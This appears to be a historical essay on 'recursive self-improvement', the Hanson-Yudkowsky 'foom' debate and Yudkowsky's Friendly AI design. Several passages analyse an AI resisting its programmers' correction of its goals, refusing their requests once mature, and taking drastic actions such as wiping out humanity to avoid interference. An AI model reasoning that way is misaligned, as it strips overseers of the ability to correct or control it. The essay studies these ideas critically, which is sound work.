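A simple growth law makes the point clearer. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities in a real system. Let *I* be the intelligence of a system, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends only on its present level:

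d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*p*

The exponent *p* measures how strongly a system's current intelligence speeds up its further improvement. If *p* is 0, the system improves at a constant rate, as it would with an outside improver whose ability never changes. At any higher value, the system's own intelligence contributes to the rate.

| *p* | *I* at time *t* | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.99 | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
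| 1/2 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.1 | 2.2 | falls as *I* rises |
| 1 | e^*t* | 2.5 | 2.7 | stays constant |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | 100 | rises as *I* rises |

All three systems are recursive, since each gain raises the speed of the next. The first grows more slowly in percentage terms over time, while the second grows at a constant percentage rate. Only the third becomes infinite in finite time, at *t* = 1. Any value of *p* above 1 gives the same result at time 1/(*p* − 1), so a system with *p* = 1.1 becomes infinite at *t* = 10. Because nothing physical can become infinite, the equation must fail before then, when the system runs out of hardware, energy or things to discover, but it may have improved enormously by that point.

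The law also obscures the fact that intelligence has no agreed unit. Measuring the same system by the logarithm of *I* would turn the exponential curve in the middle row into a straight line. A claim that intelligence will "explode" means little until we know what is growing, such as computing speed, research output or the length of task a system can finish.

### Hanson's objection and "foom"

Robin Hanson had put his finger on the exponent before anyone in this circle was using the phrase. On 8 September 1998, the day after Yudkowsky announced his document, Hanson asked what the estimates of very fast growth rested on, if not on comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. He drew three lessons from human experience:

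- Smarter creatures can carry out any one improvement more easily, but they make the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself alone.
- Big, easy gains are very rare, and most growth comes from the accumulation of many small ones.

Why, he asked, should an isolated seed AI find a long run of easy wins in its own design?

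Yudkowsky replied within about an hour. He wrote that evolution improving humans was a case of "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI was "C" optimised by "C", and nothing in nature behaved like that. He expected a series of bottlenecks and sharp "snaps", because gains either sustain themselves or die out. He expected a large snap because a first, clumsy AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain just to function. Once it became as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1 per cent of the hardware to match its old level of intelligence, and the other 99 per cent would be free.

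Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for three weeks and ended close to their real disagreement, which was whether self-improvement would make growth faster than exponential. Yudkowsky said that after every jump the AI could draw up a new list of ideas for improving itself. On 28 September Hanson granted this, but pointed out that the same was true of familiar kinds of growth, which had rarely become faster than exponential. In terms of the growth law, he accepted the feedback and asked for an argument that *p* was greater than 1.

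Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" imitates the sound of something bursting into flame and became the in-group word for an AI improving itself from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly. According to LessWrong's wiki summary of Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, when a process that is good at developing other processes turns on itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", and progress at anything like a human pace is very unlikely. This is close to his argument of ten years before.

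Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools help people make other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together in what he called a storm of mutual improvement. UberTool's founders tell investors that they have found such a set. They plan to sell almost nothing, use their tools only to improve their tools, and emerge when they can take over the world. Hanson asked whether any sensible investor would believe them. He argued that such storms usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. In his view, someone who expects a single AI project to outgrow everyone else needs to explain why it differs from UberTool.

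Yudkowsky answered that recursive self-improvement differs from earlier feedback because it can redesign the mind doing the work, whereas human toolmakers have never been able to redesign their own brains. That is a real difference, but it doesn't establish that flatline and foom are the only two outcomes. The world economy contains plenty of feedback, and it has grown roughly exponentially for a long time without either happening. Some readers also thought the old and new kinds of feedback were less distinct. One replied that computers were already helping to design the next generation of computers, and that the dramatic change would come when humans were no longer involved.

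Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) published the fullest reply to Hanson, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It recast the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

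The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came later, from the breakdown of fission products. For the "prompt" neutrons alone, which atoms release as soon as they split, *k* was 0.9946. A pile with a prompt *k* of 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second. The total return therefore matters less than how much of it comes quickly. An AI that needs a new chip factory before each improvement resembles Fermi's pile, while one that can rewrite its software or rent more servers may be "prompt critical".

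Yudkowsky then set out three positions:

- **Fizzle, with *k* below 1.** Each further gain costs exponentially more effort, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing. Millions of artificial geniuses accomplish only slightly more than one.
- **Combustion, with *k* slightly above 1.** AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work, growth speeds up, and no single system pulls away from the rest. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
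- **Explosion, with a prompt *k* well above 1.** The first system to get lasting returns improves itself far faster than its surroundings can react. This was his own view.

His main evidence for the third was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. One would expect something like that if intelligence became exponentially harder to improve. He called his version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns brains that natural selection improved, which is the weak kind of self-improvement under his 2002 definition.

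His argument from computer chips is better, and it shows where recursion enters the mathematics. If human engineers working at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, computing speed *S* grows exponentially, and in suitable units d*S*/d*t* = *S*. If the engineers are instead programs running on those computers, they do *S* times as much work in each calendar month. This brings in a second factor of *S*, so d*S*/d*t* = *S*², as in the bottom row of the table. If the programs speed up only after each doubling is complete, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months.

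Yudkowsky did not believe the figure of 36 months, but he thought the argument was suggestive, since faster engineers should make faster progress. In 2001 he put this to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts technology by extending trends such as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the work might get harder at the same rate as the engineers got better, which would leave the old trend in place. Yudkowsky asked why the two rates should match exactly. His objection is fair, but it applies only to an exact match. If the work got harder faster than the engineers got better, progress would slow down, and Hanson's first lesson from 1998 gives a reason to expect some increase in difficulty.

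Yudkowsky ended by calling the size of the returns an open problem. He had listed about a dozen growth records, from chess programs and Intel's research spending to scientific papers, and concluded that they followed no single law. Neither man could therefore win the argument by choosing the right historical comparison. They lacked a causal model that would fit all the records at once.

### On the margins, 2013 to 2015

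In 2013 few people were following this debate yet. Yudkowsky's paper was a technical report from the institute that employed him. The same institute published the debate book, whose opening pages call him "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement", though probably few others were working on these subjects.

According to Wikipedia's *Talk:Recursive self-improvement*, an editor nominated the article for deletion on 23 March 2013. The discussion ended in no consensus, which by default leaves an article in place. In April 2016 an editor copied or moved text from it into the article on the intelligence explosion. Deletion nominations are usually arguments over whether enough independent sources have covered a subject, so this one doesn't show whether the idea was sound. It is consistent with the term having circulated for more than ten years while outsiders hardly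 wrote about it.

Roman Yampolskiy tried to give the term "recursive self-improvement" an academic definition in 2015. He set aside self-modification and divided self-improvement into two kinds. Weak self-improvement tunes a program for its task without changing its underlying method, and soon meets diminishing returns. In recursive, or strong, self-improvement, the system "gets better at getting better" and may switch to a completely different method several times. Inventing a faster kind of memory counts as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself.

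Yampolskiy wrote that no working software was known to meet this standard, and he called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept". He reported that critics blamed the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a learning machine can keep improving itself without limit, when in practice such machines had always stopped improving. He considered it unsettled whether any system could deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

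Yampolskiy wrote that a true recursively self-improving system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements as time went on. This definition assumes the conclusion of Yudkowsky's argument. A system that rewrote itself a hundred times, gaining less each time, would be recursive in the ordinary sense but would fail Yampolskiy's test. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether returns diminish, which a definition can't settle.

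Yampolskiy also noticed that "self" is unclear here, because a system that has replaced nearly all of its code may no longer be the same system. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" and describing the system as one that builds a different and better system for the same goals. His name did not catch on, but the description fits current practice well.

### How AI companies took up the term

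The phrase came into wider use when language models became good at programming. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published "When AI Builds Itself". As Cunningham quotes it, they defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

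The figures in their report describe something short of full recursive self-improvement. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, but Anthropic warned that such figures probably overstate the real gain.

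Anthropic had also let Claude agents run a research project on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans had chosen the problem, and two human researchers made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total and came close to solving it. By September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026) explains that "leading" meant completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

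OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how the company will respond to dangerous capabilities, lists "AI self-improvement" as one of the risks it tracks. The highest threshold in that category is a model capable of recursively improving itself, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research and development. One test is whether the company can make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. This test measures the company's speed and doesn't require a program to modify its own code. Shivam reported in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* that in 2026 the team responsible for the framework advertised a post for a researcher on the risks of recursive self-improvement, at up to $445,000 a year.

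The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) discussed a chart showing that the daily cost of AI use per OpenAI researcher rose from about $150 in June 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, it is a small instance of the recursive self-improvement loop, in which researchers immediately use a new model to help develop its successors.

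Anthropic has also begun to use the term to justify restrictions on customers. It gave its model Claude Fable 5 safeguards that users can't see, which make the model less effective, for example by altering the prompt. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison followed the link Anthropic gave to explain them, found an article about recursive self-improvement, and thought the justification felt "pretty science-fiction".

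Other companies present recursive self-improvement as a product. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence called it the "fastest path to superintelligence" when it announced its funding, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Hanson had assumed that investors would laugh at his hypothetical UberTool, but Recursive Superintelligence raised its money before publishing any concrete technical results. Its investor GV offers the nearest modern equivalent of the seed AI argument, which is that AI is code and can now write code, so the loop can close. That conclusion is too quick, because a language model's abilities are mostly not in its code.

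Academic researchers followed in 2026, when the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement. That June, the education company DeepLearning.AI published an article titled *RSI Is the New AGI*. AGI, short for "artificial general intelligence", had been the industry's favourite abbreviation. The article quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who saw in Anthropic's statements some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs". It also mistakenly places Yudkowsky's institute at the University of California, Berkeley, which suggests that the term has spread faster than knowledge of its history. The institute is in the city of Berkeley but has never belonged to the university.

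"Intelligence explosion" has also come back with a changed meaning. Good meant that machines would far surpass human intelligence, but several of the writers Cunningham lists for 2025 define the event by its pace. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software alone, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill described one as several years of AI progress squeezed into a single year. The restriction to software recalls Yudkowsky's prompt neutrons, since it isolates the part of the feedback loop that needs no new factories. But progress could run at several times its usual speed for a year and still stop well short of what Good had in mind.

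The older, more alarming sense still appears in political writing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning of an intelligence explosion. The term "foom" has not spread in the same way, and it does not appear in Cunningham's list, which runs from Good to June 2026.

### From one program to a whole laboratory

Companies that announce recursive self-improvement mean different things by it. The Los Angeles Times found that some use the phrase whenever AI contributes anything to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper that the first kind had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called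 the second kind "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Clark named the two senses in his newsletter in June 2026, which Cunningham quotes. He distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI brings a compounding speed-up to the laboratories' work. A company can therefore truthfully say either that recursive self-improvement has begun or that it has not, depending on which version it means. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies that warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it, and the term's ambiguity makes that position easier to hold.

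Yampolskiy would have called the prosaic version indirect. He doubted in 2015 that it was self-improvement at all, because the human scientists involved stayed as they were. That objection has weakened as AI has taken over more of the work, but it is still important to know how much the remaining human work slows the whole process. In a hypothetical laboratory where AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long as before, so the laboratory would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent, the laboratory would be 5 times as fast, and at 99 per cent it would be 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes when the last human tasks disappear. Real laboratories differ from this, since AI also helps people with the tasks they keep, and experiments take computing time whoever designs them.

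Economists have reached a similar result by other means. In a 2026 paper from Cunningham's list, Charles Jones calls tasks that resist automation "weak links" and argues that nearly all of them must be automated before growth can accelerate. Davidson and three co-authors showed in the same year that growth becomes explosive only if the combined feedback from better technology and greater wealth outweighs diminishing returns. Data could eventually settle this version of the 1998 dispute.

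So far the process looks more like what Hanson described than like a seed AI. It involves thousands of people, enormous quantities of hardware and many small improvements, and several companies are advancing side by side. But this is also compatible with Yudkowsky's account of speed, since he expected slow progress with continuous human tinkering before a sudden jump. The arithmetic of the last few tasks gives some reason to think that gradual progress could end abruptly.

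Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed milestones in April 2026 that avoid the disputed phrase. A field reaches "adequacy" when AIs can just barely keep it going without people, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when it would go faster without the people. Two months later, Favaro and Clark stated that no AI could yet build its own successor alone, which implies that AI research had not reached adequacy. Their statement doesn't rule out parity, because a laboratory could depend more on its AI systems than on its staff and still need both.

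## Friendly AI, 2000 to 2001

Recursive self-improvement concerns how capable an AI could become. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for the work of solving a separate problem, what the AI would do with that capability. The earliest known use of the term dates from September 2000. He coined it while changing his mind about whether anyone should choose an AI's goals for it. For the previous two years, he had told the Extropians list that nobody should.

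### A "kind" superintelligence

Nick Bostrom was asking for something like Friendly AI before the term existed. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) described an "autopotent" system, one with complete knowledge of itself and complete power to rewire itself. The word never became common, but "Friendly AI" later covered the question in his title of what would motivate such a system.

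In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people needed to do anything about a superintelligence's motives. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, people could rely on post-Singularity minds to follow the same reasoning. Bostrom doubted that intelligence implied morality, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Bostrom (1998) proposed defining a moral system that placed great value on human survival and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Moral or not, he wrote, we would want to make sure that such minds were "kind to us humans".

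Yudkowsky answered that ensuring it would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He also objected on practical grounds that a rigid definition of "human" might condemn people to live forever in a form they could not change. Bostrom thought the risk was slim and suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. In February 1999, he added that designers could avoid unintended consequences by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its creators meant them.

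In that proposal, Bostrom anticipated much of what Yudkowsky published in 2001, but he used the word "kind" rather than "friendly". In March 1999, Yudkowsky used "friendly" as an ordinary adjective, writing that superintelligent AIs might turn out no "more hostile or less friendly" than superintelligent humans.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

The thread with this title began on 5 September 2000, when a subscriber who posted as Zero Powers said that he knew why people would want AI to be friendly, but not why the AI would want to be. He thought that if he were the AI, he would feel exploited by lesser minds with their "puny, little problems".

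Yudkowsky replied that this was how an evolved human would feel. Evolution had given people the ability to detect cheating and avoid exploitation, but an AI would not have these abilities by default. He added that if all ultimate goals were arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do". This is a weak answer, because an AI with no goals has no more reason to obey a request than to ignore it.

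Hal Finney, another subscriber, made a better argument, which was that an AI would be a coding aid before it was a genius, and at that stage people would have to direct it. He added that choosing requires some way of ranking the options, so a system that chose all its own goals would be like someone proving their own axioms. Yudkowsky asked whether, in that case, there was any problem left. Two days later he explained more plainly where the goal of being friendly to humans would come from: "Because the programming team put it there." This reversed his 1998 position.

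Powers also objected to the word "friendly". Yudkowsky had written that designers must get a friendly AI right the first time, by building one that would recover from their mistakes "because it is one's friend". Powers replied that friendship and reciprocation evolved among humans, and asked how anyone could teach an AI about friendship without also teaching it about enmity. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would not reciprocate. He said programmers needed to be friendly towards it for an engineering reason, because people who are friendly to an AI will want to tell it the truth and help it understand, and a coherent mind depends on that honesty.

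The next day Powers asked what would keep an AI friendly once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky wrote that if there is no objective morality, the questions have no answers, and the AI should keep its first instructions until it finds something better. If there is an objective morality, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". This is close to what Bostrom had urged on him in 1999. The AI would now be friendly by default, but it could still abandon friendliness if it discovered an objective morality that required it to.

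### The coinage and the change of mind

On 14 September Yudkowsky told the list he had been convinced that at some point he had to drop his other work and "go write a Webpage specifically about Friendly AI". He was answering Samantha Atkins, a subscriber who doubted that an AI could settle human conflicts without knowing what it is like to be human. His post contains the earliest known use of the term, with "Friendly" already capitalized. He did not define it, so he may have used it before, in conversation or in an unnoticed post.

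The phrase "friendly AI" may also have appeared earlier in science fiction, where benign machines were common long before 2000. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the book-length document that grew out of the planned web page, lists several novels with "FAI plot elements", including James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). But nobody is known to have used the phrase as the fixed name of a design problem before Yudkowsky.

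In the post of 14 September he also wrote that two years earlier he had thought interim goals were enough for an AI. He now believed that programmers could also give it default goals, to carry out if there was no "meaning of life" to find. He had changed his own goals in the same way, and this match between his goals and the AI's was the main reason he was confident that he could build one. This is a poor reason, and nine days earlier he himself had warned Powers against using human intuitions about goals to predict what a superintelligence would do.

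By 24 September Yudkowsky was complaining that after weeks of argument nobody was distinguishing supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only because it expects them to serve a supergoal. On 2 October Powers quoted Yudkowsky using "Friendliness" as a noun, with curiosity as one of its subgoals.

That autumn Yudkowsky also spoke about Friendly AI outside the list, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's senior associates, with Marvin Minsky in the audience. According to Yudkowsky, whose account of 24 October is one-sided, Minsky said that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. Yudkowsky considered this an elementary stage of the subject, in which a subgoal (avoiding interference) overrides the supergoal it should serve. He wrote that he had written Minsky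 off "unless something new pops up".

The dismissal of Minsky's example was too quick. Killing everyone conflicts with the AI's supergoal only if that supergoal already includes people's welfare. If the supergoal is only to find a proof, a subgoal that involves killing everyone serves it well. The example therefore shows why someone has to give the AI a better supergoal.

On 6 November, in reply to a subscriber called Spike, Yudkowsky admitted that he "used to be somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI", mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". If moral facts exist and any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and obey them, telling a superintelligence to be good is at best unnecessary. Without that assumption, an AI will care about people only if its designers make it care.

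Yudkowsky knew before 2000 that AI could kill everyone. In March 2000 he was still telling the list that there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out". He argued that people would have to face that chance eventually, and that delay gave something else time to destroy them first. He changed his mind about whether designers could and should reduce the risk by choosing the AI's goals.

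In an SL4 post of December 2004, Yudkowsky described how he had come to believe, mistakenly, in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it led him to make the opposite mistake about AIs.

### From a web page to a book

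The page took seven months to reach its first public draft. It started as a section of "Coding a Transhuman AI", the document in which Yudkowsky had introduced seed AI, and an unpublished version of 16 January 2001 ran to 187 kilobytes. On 18 April, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft for open comment. Yudkowsky reminded the list that he had set out to write "a small subpaper", but the draft was now about 740 kilobytes, more than twice as long as the rest of the parent document.

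The draft was titled "Friendly AI". In May Yudkowsky split the parent document into "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and "Creating Friendly AI". The Singularity Institute published version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI", a 909-kilobyte document, on 15 June. It came with guidelines for other AI projects, which Yudkowsky hoped would play the same role as the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines in nanotechnology.

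The magazine *Wired* covered the draft the day after its release. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) found little interest among academics. One well-known researcher, quoted anonymously, called the draft "Worthless speculation" and asked to hear back when there was running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that the problem of making it friendly would be "relatively easy to solve".

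The article also quoted opinions that Yudkowsky had held before his work on Friendly AI. In an older essay, he had given his first allegiance to the Singularity and written, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

### What the term covered

*Creating Friendly AI* introduces its subject as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The solution had to keep working however far past the human level the AI went, so Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false. The glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses:

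1. The field of study concerned with producing such actions.
2. An AI that its makers designed to be Friendly. Within the document, this means one with the particular design it describes.
3. An AI that is Friendly now.

An AI can fit the second sense without the third, because a design can fail. The second sense also makes it easy to confuse the problem with Yudkowsky's proposed solution. He illustrated this sense with the sentence "A Friendly AI would have probabilistic supergoals", meaning ultimate goals that the AI holds as uncertain. The sentence is true by definition of an AI built to his design, but it is an open question whether every AI that treats people well would need such goals. Someone who used the term loosely could easily take that question as settled.

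A separate entry defines "Friendliness" as the actions, behaviours and outcomes "that a human would view as benevolent, rather than malevolent". A Friendly AI does what you ask as long as this hurts nobody else, and it causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration. Yudkowsky used "Friendship" for the parts of the design that produce this behaviour, and called the people who would write them Friendship programmers.

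The capital F in "Friendly" seems to mark a technical term. Yudkowsky used the lower case for the everyday judgement, as when he said that the term refers to "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'". He said it implies no particular inner mechanism, "such as duplicating the human friendship instincts", so an AI could be Friendly without liking anyone.

Defining "Friendly" by what people would call benevolent raises the question of which people. Yudkowsky expected twenty futurists to give twenty different accounts of Friendly behaviour, but thought some of their disagreements would turn out to be about facts. He imagined a planet where politics is bitterly divided over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use that one.

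Yudkowsky had a more modest reply to deeper moral disagreements. He wrote that as long as 95 per cent of people think it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, programmers have "at least one definite target to aim for". He added that anyone who asks what would happen if an AI horribly misread an instruction is relying on the audience to agree that the result is horrible. This shows that the word "friendly" has some content, but only at the extreme. People who oppose extermination can still disagree about abortion, animals or the distribution of wealth, and a powerful AI would have to act on those questions too. Yudkowsky called the extreme case a "bare-bones minimum" and devoted much of the document to how an AI might find more agreement than that.

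### Goals as hypotheses

The programmers could not write down a complete and correct definition of Friendliness, so the AI had to cope with their mistakes. The central idea of *Creating Friendly AI* is that the AI should treat its ultimate goals as guesses about something outside itself, and what the programmers tell it as evidence.

The alternative is an AI that takes its goals as correct by definition. Suppose it has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI compares two futures:

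- If it stops them, its future self will work for G1, G2 and G3, so it can expect to achieve all three.
- If it lets them, its future self will work only for G1 and G2, so it can expect to achieve two out of three.

An AI with fixed supergoals stops its programmers from changing them, because it judges the futures with and without the change by its present goals. It needs no resentment or survival instinct to do so. Subgoals don't cause this problem, because an AI that pursues one only as a means will drop it on learning that it doesn't work. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be open to correction in the same way.

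Yudkowsky used a comic example to show why one obvious repair, adding a higher goal of pleasing the programmer, fails. A programmer tells an AI to love its mummy and daddy. If the AI has fixed goals, it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and won't accept a correction, since that would mean fewer copies. If its highest goal is the programmer's satisfaction, it gives up the copies at once, but proposes to rewire the programmer's brain to make him as satisfied as possible.

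Yudkowsky called his own solution "external reference semantics". There are three ways an AI might understand the statement "I am trying to achieve Friendliness":

| What the AI is trying to achieve | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Whatever its concept "Friendliness" contains | It can replace the contents with something easier |
| A fixed description, such as "fulfil requests" | It defends the description against improvement |
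| An outside thing that its description approximates | It avoids both faults, if it has good evidence about that thing |

The third is how people think about ordinary objects. Someone who believes the sky is blue doesn't think that changing the belief would change the sky.

### Why such an AI would accept correction

Yudkowsky made up some figures to illustrate how a programmer's statement would work as evidence. The AI is considering an action X and has two hypotheses. It gives a 90 per cent chance to X being Friendly and 10 per cent to X being unFriendly. It also has a model of the programmer, who will usually speak up and is usually right. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the cases divide as follows:

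| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly, given this response | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

To get the bottom row, divide the number of Friendly worlds in each column by the column's total. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that X is Friendly when the programmer says so is

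(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.9986.

A single objection from the programmer lowers the AI's confidence in X from 90 per cent to almost zero. Silence raises it slightly, because this programmer is more likely to comment on something bad.

The table shows that the AI would believe a correction. To see why it would want one, add some invented payoffs. Let X be worth 1 if it is Friendly and −5 if it is not, and let doing nothing be worth 0. If the AI goes ahead without consulting anyone, it expects

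0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

If it lets the programmer speak, and drops X when he objects, it expects

0.89991 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.85.

The uncertain AI therefore does about twice as well, by its own standards, if it listens to the programmer, and it would lose by silencing the programmer. An AI that is certain X is Friendly expects a value of 1 from going ahead and 0.9999 from listening, since the programmer might object by mistake. By its estimate, a correction can only make the outcome worse. The two AIs put the same value on every outcome and differ only in how sure they are that X is Friendly.

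With these payoffs, the method stops working once the AI is more than about 99.998 per cent sure of X, because it then does better to ignore objections. The AI would also stop listening if it decided that the programmer was as likely to object to a Friendly action as to an unFriendly one, because his objections would then carry no information. The AI therefore accepts correction only as long as it believes that its programmers know something it doesn't.

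Yudkowsky accepted this and wanted it for a mature AI. He wrote that a mature Friendly AI would be independent of its programmers and would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from another human. This is an advantage if the AI's judgement has become better than theirs, but if the AI has become confidently wrong, the programmers lose their means of repairing it just when they need it. The design depends on the AI learning what Friendliness is before it stops deferring to its programmers.

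He also saw a problem with the AI's trust in its programmers. A young AI believes that their statements are reliable because they told it so. He called this circular but not fatal, since a reliable person can truthfully claim to be reliable. But it limits how far anyone can strengthen an AI's goals by insisting on them. If the AI later reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2 per cent chance its makers were deluded about everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. If it catches them in a deliberate lie, it may come to doubt everything they have taught it. He had tried to explain this engineering reason for honesty to Powers.

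An AI may also be willing to accept correction but act before receiving it. In a later version of the mummy-and-daddy story, the AI agrees to revise its goals and apologises for having already transformed the American Midwest during the conversation. Only the AI in the last version checks first, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

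The hardest question about the design is what makes the AI's guesses about Friendliness right or wrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky would have answered that objective morality did. The 2001 design kept the structure of his interim goal system but grounded Friendliness in "the forces that produce philosophies", the mental machinery that all humans share and use to arrive at their different moral views. He hoped that an AI that understood this machinery could correct even an error that all its programmers had made.

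Yudkowsky could not settle whether that machinery would lead to one answer, or to nearly the same answer whoever built the AI, which is a question about human psychology. He called complete agreement an ideal and asked only for "sufficient" convergence. This was the first part of the theory he revised. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) presented its proposal as an update to the definition of Friendliness.

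### What the word suggested

The word "Friendly" most plainly suggested benevolence. Yudkowsky explained it as "benevolent" in a notice he wrote for the Foresight Institute about the April draft. The institute's website ran the notice under the joking heading "smart-allies-not-enemies dept."

Yudkowsky had in mind something closer to an ally than a servant. He wrote that he was aiming for a mind like Martin Luther King's, not a "lumbering robot", with at least as much philosophical sophistication as any human who ever lived. Programmers and AI would cooperate because their wills were close enough to agree, a condition he called "unity of will". The programmers could then ask a young AI to help build safeguards against its own possible faults, and it would understand why they were needed. He also predicted that the best Friendship programmers would at some stage try to become Friendly themselves,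 since a person can fully observe how decisions build on one another only in their own mind.

The word also made AI safety sound like a design task. Yudkowsky argued that films and folklore had taught people an "adversarial attitude", so they imagine the AI as a resentful slave or a treacherous partner and pile up defences against it. He thought that such defences came too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He therefore rejected control as an aim and Asimov's laws as a method. People who decide to cross the street don't worry about misreading the decision as an order to pave it over, because the same mind forms the wish and interprets it. He wanted the AI's wishes to be its own in that way. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) regretted that the *Wired* article had left out the words "Friendliness is not imposed,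 it's what the AI *wants* to do".

In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that "we" have no such power, because a ban in some countries would leave the work to others. He thought it better to pick the technology one liked and speed it up. The term "Friendly AI" suited this strategy because it named something people could fund and build, rather than a catastrophe they could only try to avoid.

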